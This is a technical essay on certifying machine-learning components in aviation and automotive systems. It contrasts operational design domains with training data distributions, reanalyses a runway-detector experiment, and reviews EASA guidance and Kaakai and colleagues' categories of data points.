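| Checks in use | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Error rate among rejected (arithmetic) | Error rate among accepted (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
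| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| Domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21.2% | 19.5% |
| Domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Distribution and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26.0% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

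Being outside this domain barely predicted error. The detector was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the cone and about 20% of those inside. Roughly 453 test images were outside, and the detector got about 102 of them wrong, compared with the 89 expected at the error rate inside the cone. If the images were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in five. Many of them show the same runway, so they are not fully independent, and chance could produce such a gap more often.

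The published figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy more than half as large as the gap. Dario and colleagues report that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, it must have missed 21.9%, but they count only 20.2% of images as wrong.

A weak link between the cone and the errors is not very surprising, because Cappi and colleagues based the cone on aeronautical documentation about how aircraft land, not on measurements of where a detector starts to fail. An image taken at 10.5° of roll is outside the cone but looks almost the same as one taken at 9.5°, which is inside. If random noise caused most of the departures, most of them were probably small. A boundary that excludes night or dense fog would presumably separate easy images from hard ones much better, so the result for this cone does not show that domains in general are uninformative.

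Only the model-scope check picked out a group with a clearly higher error rate, 38% against 18%. It still accepted four fifths of the images the model got wrong, so it is a rough estimate of the model scope at best.

Dario and colleagues find that the three checks together catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone, and they conclude that the checks complement each other. However, most of the gain comes from rejecting more images. Together, the checks reject 40.8% of all images and catch errors amounting to 9.7% of the test set. Rejecting the same number of images at random would catch errors amounting to about 8.2%.

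### How many images the nested diagram leaves out

The results for single checks and pairs determine the share of images in each combination. The domain check rejects 20.5% of images, the distribution check rejects 19.1%, and at least one of the two rejects 34.9%. The share that both reject is therefore 20.5 + 19.1 − 34.9 = 4.7%. The same arithmetic, done separately for right and wrong outputs, gives the shares for all eight combinations.

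| Cone and distribution check | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cone, passes the distribution check | 52.3% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Inside the cone, fails it | 11.6% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Outside the cone, passes it | 12.5% | 3.3% | 21% |
| Outside the cone, fails it | 3.4% | 1.3% | 28% |

The three combinations missing from the diagram contain 12.5 + 3.3 + 3.4 = 19.2% of the test images. The 28% in the last row is based on only about 100 images. The distribution check passed 77% of the images outside the cone, nearly the same share as the 82% inside it. The images that pass this check therefore extend far beyond the cone, even though every training image came from inside it.

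The check may be too crude, because brightness, saturation, entropy and edges have little to do with the angle of the aircraft. A check that compared the position and shape of the runway might reject more of the images outside the cone. If so, whether the distribution lies inside the domain depends on which test of resemblance the engineers choose, and they cannot establish it in advance with a diagram. Nesting the sets wrongly describes where about one in five of these test images lie, but it is reasonable as a rule for the order of checks, because a system that has already rejected an image for being outside the domain does not need to check whether it resembles the training data.

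Nearly two thirds of the detector's errors, 12.7 of the 20.2 percentage points, were inside both the domain and the distribution, meaning that the images were inside the cone and passed the distribution check. Judging by these two checks, these errors are equivalent to the taxiway example.

The distribution check rejected 18% of the test images inside the cone, which also casts doubt on the common practice of counting test images as in-distribution by definition. That practice assumes that test and training images come from the same distribution. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example threshold. Cutting off 1% at each end of all four properties should reject at most 8% of images from the training distribution, if the check's fitted curves are accurate. The actual rate was probably higher because the model learned from 22 runways and the test used 79 others, with different ground around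 them.

### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the domain check could not detect the damage. The three numbers in each cell are for small, medium and large damage, and the last two columns total the wrong and right outputs that each check rejected.

| Damage | Wrong outputs | Rejected by distribution check (arithmetic) | Rejected by model-scope check (arithmetic) |
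|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Extra brightness | 28, 45, 61% | 81, 98, 100% | 15, 22, 30% |
| Defocus blur | 25, 42, 62% | 34, 100, 100% | 14, 21, 28% |
| Fog | 24, 26, 29% | 40, 79, 95% | 13, 14, 17% |
| Frosted blur | 27, 39, 41% | 20, 19, 72% | 14, 17, 19% |
| Gaussian noise | 32, 60, 82% | 100, 100, 100% | 15, 18, 13% |

The distribution check can reject images as unfamiliar when the detector handles them correctly, and accept images that the detector gets wrong. In the heaviest fog, the check rejected 95% of the images, but the detector was right on 71%. With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate almost doubled from its original 20%, while the check rejected no more images than it did without the blur.

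Dario and colleagues reserve their category of distribution problems for images inside the domain. Their written domain excludes fog, so by their own definitions a foggy image is a domain violation. They count it as a distribution problem because their domain check covers only the cone, and LARD has no weather records to check against. Judged by the written domain, the fog images are the clearest measured case of a model handling inputs that its designers had ruled out. However, the 71% is weak evidence about landing in real fog, because the fog in these images is an effect added to a finished picture, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

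The written domain does not mention camera faults such as blur and noise. Under Shakeri's permissive assumption, which allows whatever the specification leaves out, a noisy image taken inside the cone on a clear day is therefore inside the domain, while a foggy image from the same position is outside. Yet the noisy images were harder for the detector, which got 82% of those with the heaviest noise wrong, compared with 29% of those with the heaviest fog.

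The results under the heaviest noise also show that a check for model scope can differ greatly from the model scope itself. The detector was right on only 18% of these images, but the check accepted 87% of them. The detector was wrong more often on the images the check accepted (89%) than on those it rejected (36%). This is probably because the check examines the network's values only for rectangles that the detector draws. When heavy noise hides the runway completely, the detector draws no rectangle, so the check accepts the image even though the detector missed the runway.

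## Why the two are often treated as one

In the runway experiment, the domain check and the distribution check rejected mostly different images. Many engineers and researchers nevertheless treat the domain and the training distribution as the same thing. The habit comes partly from vocabulary, and also from how developers test models, how they collect data, and why they choose machine learning.

### Two meanings of "domain"

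Machine learning researchers usually define a domain as a distribution. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of methods for making models work on new kinds of data, defines a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), another survey, defines it as data sampled from such a distribution. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) includes the sets of possible inputs and outputs in its definition, along with a probability distribution, and counts two domains as different if any of the three differs.

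Under that last definition, the passenger airline and the cargo operator have different domains simply because they land at night in different proportions. A safety engineer would say they share one domain and use it differently. Each usage is consistent within its own field, but a sentence like "we tested the model in its target domain" means something different in each.

In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) state that readers can treat "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" as interchangeable "in this work". They abbreviate "out-of-domain" to OOD, which is also the usual abbreviation for "out-of-distribution" and is easy to misread as ODD.

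Sämann and Gross trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene, using 2,392 simulated images, all showing dawn. They tested it on another 1,775 dawn images as "in-domain" data and on 13,921 images of other conditions, including summer, winter, night, fog and rain, as "out-of-domain" data. The network was much less accurate on the second group. To tell the groups apart, they added a part that reconstructs each input image from the network's internal values, assuming it would do worse on unfamiliar images. The reconstruction scores for single images overlapped, but averages over 50 images separated the groups completely. At five images a second, this method produces one reliable result every ten seconds.

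Few manufacturers would limit a car's ODD to dawn. If the ODD also included summer days, this detector would raise an alarm on a permitted trip. Sämann and Gross present the method as a way to detect when "the vehicle leaves the domain", and suggest that certification may require this ability. Their description is accurate in their sense of "domain", but a certification authority would probably expect the alarm at the limits of permitted use.

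Hodge and colleagues' diagram separates the operational design domain (ODD) from what the model has learned, but they also write that detecting when a system has left its ODD is "the job of" out-of-distribution detection. Such a detector compares new inputs with the training data, so it can do this only if the training data have the same boundary as the ODD. In the runway experiment, the distribution check missed most of the images outside the landing cone.

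### One distribution for training, testing and use

Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* calls it a core assumption that training and test data are independent draws from one distribution. The closed-world assumption extends this to the data the system meets in use. Under that assumption, the system meets the same conditions in use as in training, in the same proportions, so the operational domain has no separate role.

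The mathematics of learning reinforces the habit. Suppose training picks a model from $C$ candidates, and the model makes no mistakes on $m$ training examples. A candidate whose true error rate is above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such candidate does so is therefore at most $Ce^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound that Condurache derives, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

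$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{m}\left(\ln C + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With 20,000 examples, a million candidates and a $\delta$ of 5%, the limit is 0.084%. The formula uses only the amount of data, the number of candidates and the confidence level. It has no terms for operating conditions such as night, snow or distance, so a developer can calculate the limit without writing down a domain.

Condurache knows that the assumption can fail. His list of safety concerns includes samples that don't cover the problem, rare events missing from the data, and conditions that change after deployment. But these concerns are not part of the formula, so a developer who only does the calculation will not encounter them.

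### Data collected to match a written domain

Developers of safety-critical systems often define the operational domain first and then collect data to match it. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical applications, mainly in the automotive and telecommunications industries. One, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, said of the operational design domain (ODD) that "of course it translates into data requirements", and also asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

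An ODD that permits all three doesn't answer that question. Another interviewee was required to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant in practice. Six of the ten interviewees said that missing requirements for variety, or missing criteria for completeness, were a reason data selection had become disconnected from the system's requirements. Heyn and colleagues also found that companies often select data according to habits that nobody has properly documented.

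Somebody still chooses the proportions, if only by deciding on which days the test car goes out. Afterwards, the people who train and test the model work mostly with the files, and they can easily assume that the files match the written domain because that was the plan. The files may not match, as in the runway dataset, where more than a third of the training images that Dario and colleagues checked were outside the published ranges.

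*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) gives an example of environment requirements written as a "data distribution matrix", with separate performance requirements for combinations such as fine weather at night. Such a table could answer the test engineer's question about proportions, but it could also cause a new confusion if it described both the environment and the dataset. A small share for night might mean the system will rarely operate at night, or only that the developers planned to collect few night images.

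### Data in place of a specification

Developers often choose machine learning because nobody can write complete rules for the task. The ML Certification Workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of detecting pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Changing the requirement to "person" includes them, but the dictionary defines that word as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. The workgroup concludes that data may sometimes be "the only way to specify the intended function", and that the dataset must be treated as part of the system's specification.

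*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the training data and learning settings as the source of most, if not all, of the low-level functional requirements. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* similarly calls training data a large, indirect part of the design specification. Dario and colleagues apply the idea to the domain itself, writing that in most cases developers use machine learning because they cannot specify an operational domain well. They add that engineers can still state operating conditions for the whole system, such as position, speed and weather.

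That qualification matters because a specification has to cover both what counts as a correct output and the conditions under which the system must produce one. Examples may be the best available description of a pedestrian, since nobody can define exactly what one looks like in pixels. But developers can state the operating conditions directly, such as "daylight only, below 60 km/h", so they don't need to use examples to determine whether the car may drive at night.

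Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, object even to the more limited use of data as a description of the function, arguing that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". A training set contains a finite number of cases and may not represent the rest, whereas a rule such as "stop for anyone in the road" also applies to people nobody has photographed. They also deny that training amounts to verification, because the training algorithm fits the model to those same examples.

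People are understandably tempted to treat data as a specification, because much of established safety practice needs one. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods still applied, even if engineers could interpret the implementation.

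### The argument from a passed test

Together, these habits support an argument that people seldom write out in full:

1. The developers collected the data within the domain.
2. The data therefore represent the domain.
3. The test data come from the same source as the training data.
4. The model passes the test.
5. The model therefore works throughout the domain.

The data come from within the domain if each image, considered separately, falls within it. Developers can check this only if they recorded the relevant conditions, and the runway dataset includes position but not weather.

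A collection of images can fail to represent the domain even when every image falls inside it. Ten thousand photographs of one runway at noon, for example, could all be inside the domain but leave out its other runways and times of day. To represent the domain, the collection needs examples from every part that matters, in proportions that match operation or that someone has recorded and can correct for. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, so the gaps may well be in the most hazardous conditions. Salay and Czarnecki note that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because such cases are often rare in operation too.

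Test data from the same source as the training data give a fair estimate of performance on similar images, if the test images are independent of the training images. Condurache lists a lack of independence as a safety concern. But the weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the data represent the domain, and the test can't reveal when that assumption is false, as with the runways photographed only in summer.

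How much a passing test result proves depends on the pass mark. An average score can hide complete failure in one condition, as with the detector that missed every runway with snow beside it. The pass mark also has to relate to performance in service. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* lists as an open challenge how to translate a model's performance on a validation dataset into the system's performance in operation.

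"Throughout the domain" covers every permitted condition for as long as the system is in use. The premises support only the much narrower claim that the model's average error on further images from the same source will probably be close to the test result. Even if the data matched operating conditions on the day of the test, the mix of inputs may drift over time, as Salay and Czarnecki point out.

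### When the shortcut does little harm

If the model's error rate is low in every part of the domain, the mix of conditions hardly matters. Writing $e(c)$ for the error rate under condition $c$ and $Q(c)$ for how often that condition occurs in operation,

$$\sum_c Q(c)\,e(c) \le \max_c e(c)$$

An operator who stays inside the domain cannot have an average error rate higher than the rate for the worst single condition. If developers have measured the error rate for every condition, confusing the domain with the distribution will not mislead them much.

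Testing every combination of conditions is practical only with a few measurable parameters. Dividing each of three parameters into ten ranges gives 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 tests at 100 tests per combination. Ten parameters divided the same way would need a trillion tests. The parameters must also determine the model's input almost completely. Otherwise the error rate for a condition depends on unlisted details and can differ between operators.

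ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, comes close to meeting these requirements. Its existing version looks up the advice in about 2 gigabytes of tables, and researchers have built a 3-megabyte neural network to replace them. Since the tables contain the answers, developers can generate examples as densely and evenly as they like. The network could still change its advice abruptly between neighbouring examples, but researchers used the Reluplex method to prove certain properties for whole ranges of inputs. One is that the network gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Such a proof does not depend on the distribution of inputs, though Reluplex handles only some kinds of property and networks of moderate size.

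Sometimes engineers know the operational distribution from another source. A Kalman filter estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, and its behaviour depends on statistics about the noise, much as a learned model depends on data. The workgroup notes that an aviation standard, DO-229, can prescribe the type and number of tests for such filters because engineers have precise statistical models of the environment, including satellite positioning errors and the effects of the ionosphere, and the input space is usually small.

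A camera makes the requirements harder to meet, even in a small domain. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues used a drone to simulate an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site. The ODD limited the drone to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts of up to 10°, at one airfield with a uniform background. The flights took place in daylight and good weather. Condurache argues that developers can collect the training data in a limited number of rounds when a problem has limited variability. A team could photograph this airfield across the permitted range of heights and angles.

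The limits apply to the drone, however, not to the people below it. In the flight demonstration, puppets stood in for people, and the listed limits don't cover how a real person might be dressed or whether they would be standing or lying down. The background would also change if the drone left the airfield, and Torens and colleagues expect the task to become harder once it includes trees, streets, cars and houses.

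## How aviation guidance relates operating conditions to data

A company that wants to put a learned model in a European aircraft has to convince EASA that the model is safe. The agency distinguishes operating conditions from data and asks the company to document each step from one to the other. It set out these steps in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024.

The Concept Paper is early guidance, not law. The agency wrote it while preparing formal rules, but can already refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and only models that have stopped learning by the time of approval. It mainly lists objectives for the applicant, each with a code such as DA-03, and suggests ways to meet many of them.

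### From the operational domain to the dataset

Aviation engineers already record the conditions in which a product should work. EASA considers this practice too informal for systems that contain machine learning, so an applicant must define an operational domain (OD) for the whole system. The OD is part of the concept of operations, a document that describes who will use the system, for what and how. It covers weather, geography and flight conditions, and the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

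The people who train the model need more detail than the operational domain (OD) provides. An OD might specify that the system works in daylight. For a camera, EASA suggests that the operational design domain (ODD) of the AI/ML constituent, the bounded group of hardware and software that contains the model, could also include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The applicant must trace each ODD parameter to an OD parameter where one exists. If blur has no counterpart in the OD, the applicant has to pass the new requirement back to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who might not otherwise learn that camera vibration matters.

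The OD and ODD ranges need not match. For example, the ODD can have stricter weather limits to keep the design within conditions where the model performs as required. In exceptional cases, an ODD range can be wider than the OD range, because this may improve the model's performance. Some of the runway dataset's images from outside the landing cone could therefore have been acceptable if the developers had declared wider ranges for the model.

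If developers find that their runway detector fails in rain, they can remove rain from the ODD, and the detector may then meet its performance requirement throughout the ODD. EASA suggests that they could stop refining the ODD once the model performs well enough. The aircraft will still fly in rain, because the OD has not changed, so the pilot or some other equipment has to find the runway. The ODD is now closer to the model scope, and a claim about performance "throughout the ODD" covers less of the flying the system was meant for.

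The main steps are as follows.

| Step | Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| System | CO-04 | Describe how people will use the system, and define the OD |
| AI/ML constituent | DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the OD |
| Data requirements | DA-04 | State what the data must be like, including how complete, representative and independent |
| Collection | DM-01 | Collect data in accordance with the ODD and the data requirements |
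| Datasets | DM-06 | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets |
| Data checks | DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements |
| Model test | LM-09 | Measure performance on the test data; the result goes to the safety assessment |
| Closing checks | DM-08, LM-16 | Confirm that the ODD and data were appropriate and that verification is complete |

Before data collection starts, experts in the system and in machine learning review the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies. EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for datasets of adequate quality. Developers will often get the ODD wrong at first, and the closing checks include reassessing it.

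### Completeness, representativeness and frequencies

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each ODD parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each combination of intervals, or condition cell. For the runway detector, eight intervals of slope and six of distance would give 48 cells, and any cell without images would be a gap. The applicant chooses the interval widths, and wide intervals can hide gaps. For example, a single cell from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles would look full even if no image came from the last mile.

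Another suggested method, principal component analysis, reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that people can plot them. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. Developers may need to add examples where the plot is empty and remove some where the points are densely clustered.

Representativeness is defined differently and requires the data to have been "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The wording is awkward because sampling uniformly usually means giving every part of the space the same chance, and the right distribution is rarely uniform. Landing aircraft mostly fly close to a 3° slope, so a dataset in operational proportions has a dense cluster there, which would appear on the plot as a possible fault. Thinning that cluster would make the dataset more even but less like the data seen in operation.

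EASA nevertheless wants each of the three datasets to be both complete and representative. An applicant could meet both requirements by keeping the operational proportions and collecting enough data to fill even the rarest cell. If that cell accounts for one image in 10,000 and the applicant wants 100 examples of it, the dataset needs about a million images. Stratified sampling, one of the methods the guidance lists, would require fewer images because it fixes the number of examples from each group. The applicant would then have to reweight the test results to recover the operational average.

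An applicant also needs to know how often each condition occurs, because nobody can check a dataset against an unknown distribution. Objective DA-03 calls for the ODD's parameters, and its notes cover ranges and dependencies, but the applicant needs the frequencies whether or not the ODD lists them. To compare the dataset with the expected distribution, EASA suggests standard statistical tests such as the chi-square test, which sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

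Suppose a dataset has 950 day images and 50 night images. A passenger airline that makes 5% of its landings at night would expect exactly these numbers, so the chi-square statistic is 0. The cargo operator that lands at night 60% of the time would expect 400 and 600:

$$\frac{(950-400)^2}{400} + \frac{(50-600)^2}{600} \approx 1{,}260$$

At the usual 5% significance level, a value above 3.84 counts as a mismatch. The same images, collected for the same ODD, are therefore representative for one operator but far from representative for the other.

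The suggested guidance on representativeness does not explain how to obtain the reference distribution. EASA acknowledges that reliable information about distributions within the ODD is hard to get, and calls this a major difficulty in assessing completeness. The difficulty applies more to representativeness, since completeness can be assessed by counting the images in each cell, which requires only a list of cells.

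Tests on a few parameters may also be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. As an alternative, EASA describes a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. The function should return high values for in-distribution datasets and low values for others, so testing it requires examples of both. Comparing the training set with the test set is easier, but it would not reveal a condition, such as snow, that is missing from both.

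For safety-related applications, EASA would ideally have applicants collect real test data and add synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at the limits of the flight envelope. In the published runway test set, however, nearly all the images are synthetic.

### What the tests have to cover

The closing checks require test data that cover the whole ODD. For performance evaluation, EASA asks for "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. Ten parameters with ten intervals each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of intervals, for a total of 4,500. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few hundred well-chosen tests could cover them all.

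Such a plan would include night with rain, rain with city lights, and night with city lights, but it might never combine all three. A detector that mistakes a wet, lit street for a runway only at night could therefore pass. The wording also does not specify how many tests each pair needs. One test per pair would show that the developers had tried the combination, but it would provide almost no information about the error rate under those conditions.

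EASA asks developers to check that a model is stable across its whole operational design domain (ODD), both in ordinary conditions and at the domain's limits. A model is stable if small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt its output. Separate robustness tests cover adverse weather, inputs from outside the training distribution, and inputs deliberately designed to make the model fail.

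Applicants must also provide a generalisation bound, which EASA describes as a limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error expected in operation. That description is correct only if the training data follow the same distribution as the data seen in operation, so the bound depends on the earlier check of representativeness.

Even with perfectly representative data, the bound may be too loose to use. One formula that EASA gives depends on the number of training examples, $n$, and on the VC dimension, $d$, which measures how flexible a family of models is:

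$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a VC dimension of one million, ten million training images and a $\delta$ of 5%, the limit is about 55 percentage points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, applicants can use bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity if they have a large test set in addition to their training data.

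EASA's requirements for systems in service again distinguish between conditions and data, listing monitoring of the ODD and detection of out-of-distribution inputs as separate items. This fits the results of the runway experiment.

### What the applicant still has to decide

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet the objectives. Werner's framework, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tries to fill this gap, mainly in the first part of the chain. Developers write a concept of operations, define the OD, and break the system down into functions. They then use these documents to derive the constituent's ODD and work out the implications for its architecture.

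A traceable ODD lets a reviewer find out where a limit came from, but EASA still leaves the applicant to set the width of the intervals, choose the statistical tests, and define acceptable levels for the model's stability and robustness. Two companies with identical ODDs could make different choices and reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset. EASA asks applicants to set requirements for a method before they select it, to discourage them from choosing one because it gives the answer they want.

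EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from an EU-funded research project on approving machine learning, offers a grid to help developers choose methods for checking whether data are complete and representative. The grid alone is unlikely to settle the choice, since EASA concluded from the same project that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, usually, a great deal of expert judgement.

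### Rules and standards in preparation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It presents them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 in that section requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's intended purpose.

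Article 10 will mostly affect aircraft manufacturers indirectly because, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act has limited direct application to civil aviation and relies on the sector's own legislation to bring in AI requirements. EASA is basing its rulemaking on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, so the paper's chain from OD to test data is probably the starting point for the binding rules.

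The proposal is not yet final. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Comments on it closed on 12 August 2026.

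EASA still treats the operational domain and data separately in its more recent advice. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities suggests questions that a regulator could put to an applicant (EASA, 2026). One question covers the boundaries of the intended operational domain, and another, under a different heading, covers how the applicant selected the datasets and made sure they were representative.

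EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International are jointly preparing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

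### A take-off model and its smaller domain

Fateh Kaakai co-chairs that working group. In a 2023 paper, Kaakai and colleagues set out terms that they expected the standard to use. They start from data, whereas car manufacturers tend to start from driving scenarios. They define an OD as a specification of all the foreseeable operating conditions in which a product should fulfil its missions. Engineers then allocate the OD to the parts of the system, much as they allocate requirements, and each part's share is its ODD. The constituent and the model inside it each have an ODD, and the model's may be smaller.

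Kaakai and colleagues use a flight envelope to show how the domains can differ. The aircraft's OD is the full envelope. The domain of a constituent that works only during take-off is the low, slow part of it, up to Mach 0.4 and down to 1,300 feet below sea level. If the developers have too little data on take-offs from below sea level, Kaakai and colleagues restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above but leave the constituent's domain unchanged.

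Amsterdam's Schiphol airport is about 11 feet below sea level, so a take-off there would be inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's. The constituent's pre-processing must catch such inputs and keep them from reaching the model, and the subsystem can switch to an alternative function. The system can't use the model at a few airports, but nobody has to claim that the model works where it had too little training data.

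A domain can also be too small by mistake. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the domain's limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. The designers either meant to exclude these aircraft or missed a requirement and will discover the omission in service. In the second case, Kaakai and colleagues extend the constituent's domain to Mach 0.5 and call this the "as-operated" domain, as opposed to the "as-specified" one. A dataset that perfectly represented the original domain would not have revealed the mistake, because the collection plan would have excluded every flight above Mach 0.4.

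### Seven kinds of data point

Kaakai and colleagues classify the data a system can encounter by its position relative to the domain. All their examples come from the take-off envelope.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits, and correct under the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
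| Feasible corner case | Parameters are at their limits together, in a combination the system should handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Infeasible corner case | Parameters are at their limits together, in a combination outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft, for the constituent as first specified |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of an error in handling the data | A point at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 ft that a scaling error moves to 2,000 ft |
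| Novelty | Inside the domain as described, but a missing parameter should have excluded it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, which warm air makes look like Mach 0.225 |

A point's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model, because 0 ft is the model's lower altitude limit, but it is nominal for the constituent, whose domain continues below sea level. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the constituent. A change to the specification can also change a point's category. Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft is an outlier until the constituent's domain is extended to Mach 0.5, when it becomes a feasible corner case.

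Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. They presumably meant "at least two", because they also say that the categories do not overlap, and their examples of corner cases all have two parameters at their limits.

Sorting data this way helps engineers decide how to handle each category. If training and testing have shown that the model performs poorly on certain nominal inputs, a monitor can detect and replace those exact inputs. The constituent can filter out outliers before they reach the model. Inliers are harder to catch because they look like normal data. If a scaling mistake turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, the model receives an altitude that is ordinary for a take-off. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs. A second altitude source that reads 20,000 ft would expose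 the error, unless the same scaling mistake affected it.

### Why the listed parameters cannot reveal novelty data

A take-off on a hot day can produce the same altitude and Mach number as a slower take-off in cooler air. A monitor that receives only those two values must therefore accept both take-offs or reject both, whatever its threshold. More training data of the same type would not help the model either, because it receives the same two values and has to give the same output for both take-offs.

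The Mach numbers in the table exaggerate the effect of temperature. The standard air temperature at 14,000 ft is about −13 °C, and the speed of sound rises with the square root of the absolute temperature. For temperature alone to reduce Mach 0.3 to Mach 0.225 at the same true airspeed, the air would have to be at about 190 °C. Air 30 °C warmer than standard would give roughly Mach 0.28. The same reasoning applies to a small difference, but whether that difference is dangerous depends on how sensitive the model's output is.

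Adding a thermometer would solve the problem and make temperature a parameter of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues write that novelty data would have been nominal if they were detectable, because developers would already have included the relevant feature. By their own definition, however, a better description of the domain would make such data outliers. The data would be nominal only if the improved domain permitted take-offs in hot air and the developers trained the model for them.

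If hot air causes the model to produce a control value outside the permitted range, a simple check on the output can detect the problem. Kaakai and colleagues consider this possible in some circumstances but put more emphasis on finding the right parameters during development. Statistics over many flights could also help. If the airline starts flying to hotter places, the recorded Mach numbers at a given airport may drift downwards, even though each one looks normal by itself.

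A missing parameter is more likely to be detectable when the model's input is a camera image. The runway domain does not list snow on the ground, so a check of the listed position and tilt cannot detect it. But snow is visible in the image, and a check on the image might reject the image as unlike the training data. In the take-off example, a missing parameter is undetectable because the model's only inputs are the listed parameters. An image contains far more information than its domain description, though some missing parameters, such as the true width of a distant runway, may not be detectable from it.

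### Nominal data and the "ODD statistical distribution"

Kaakai and colleagues define nominal data as points in the interior of an "ODD statistical distribution", provided that they are correct under the requirements. This definition takes frequency into account, whereas edge and corner cases are defined only by whether parameters have reached their limits.

A region's interior is every point not on its boundary, but a distribution has no clear interior until somebody chooses a probability cut-off. The point at Mach 0.225 and 14,000 ft is plainly inside the permitted region, and the paper counts it as nominal. Take-offs from that altitude are rare, because very few airports are that high. If "interior" meant the part of the distribution that contains 99% of take-offs, the point would probably be excluded. It would then fit no other category, because it is not at a limit, outside the domain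 or the result of an error.

In the paper, a domain description can include distributions, so the phrase may refer to a domain described that way. However, the examples can be understood using ranges alone, and they all make sense if "nominal" means "inside the permitted region and away from its limits".

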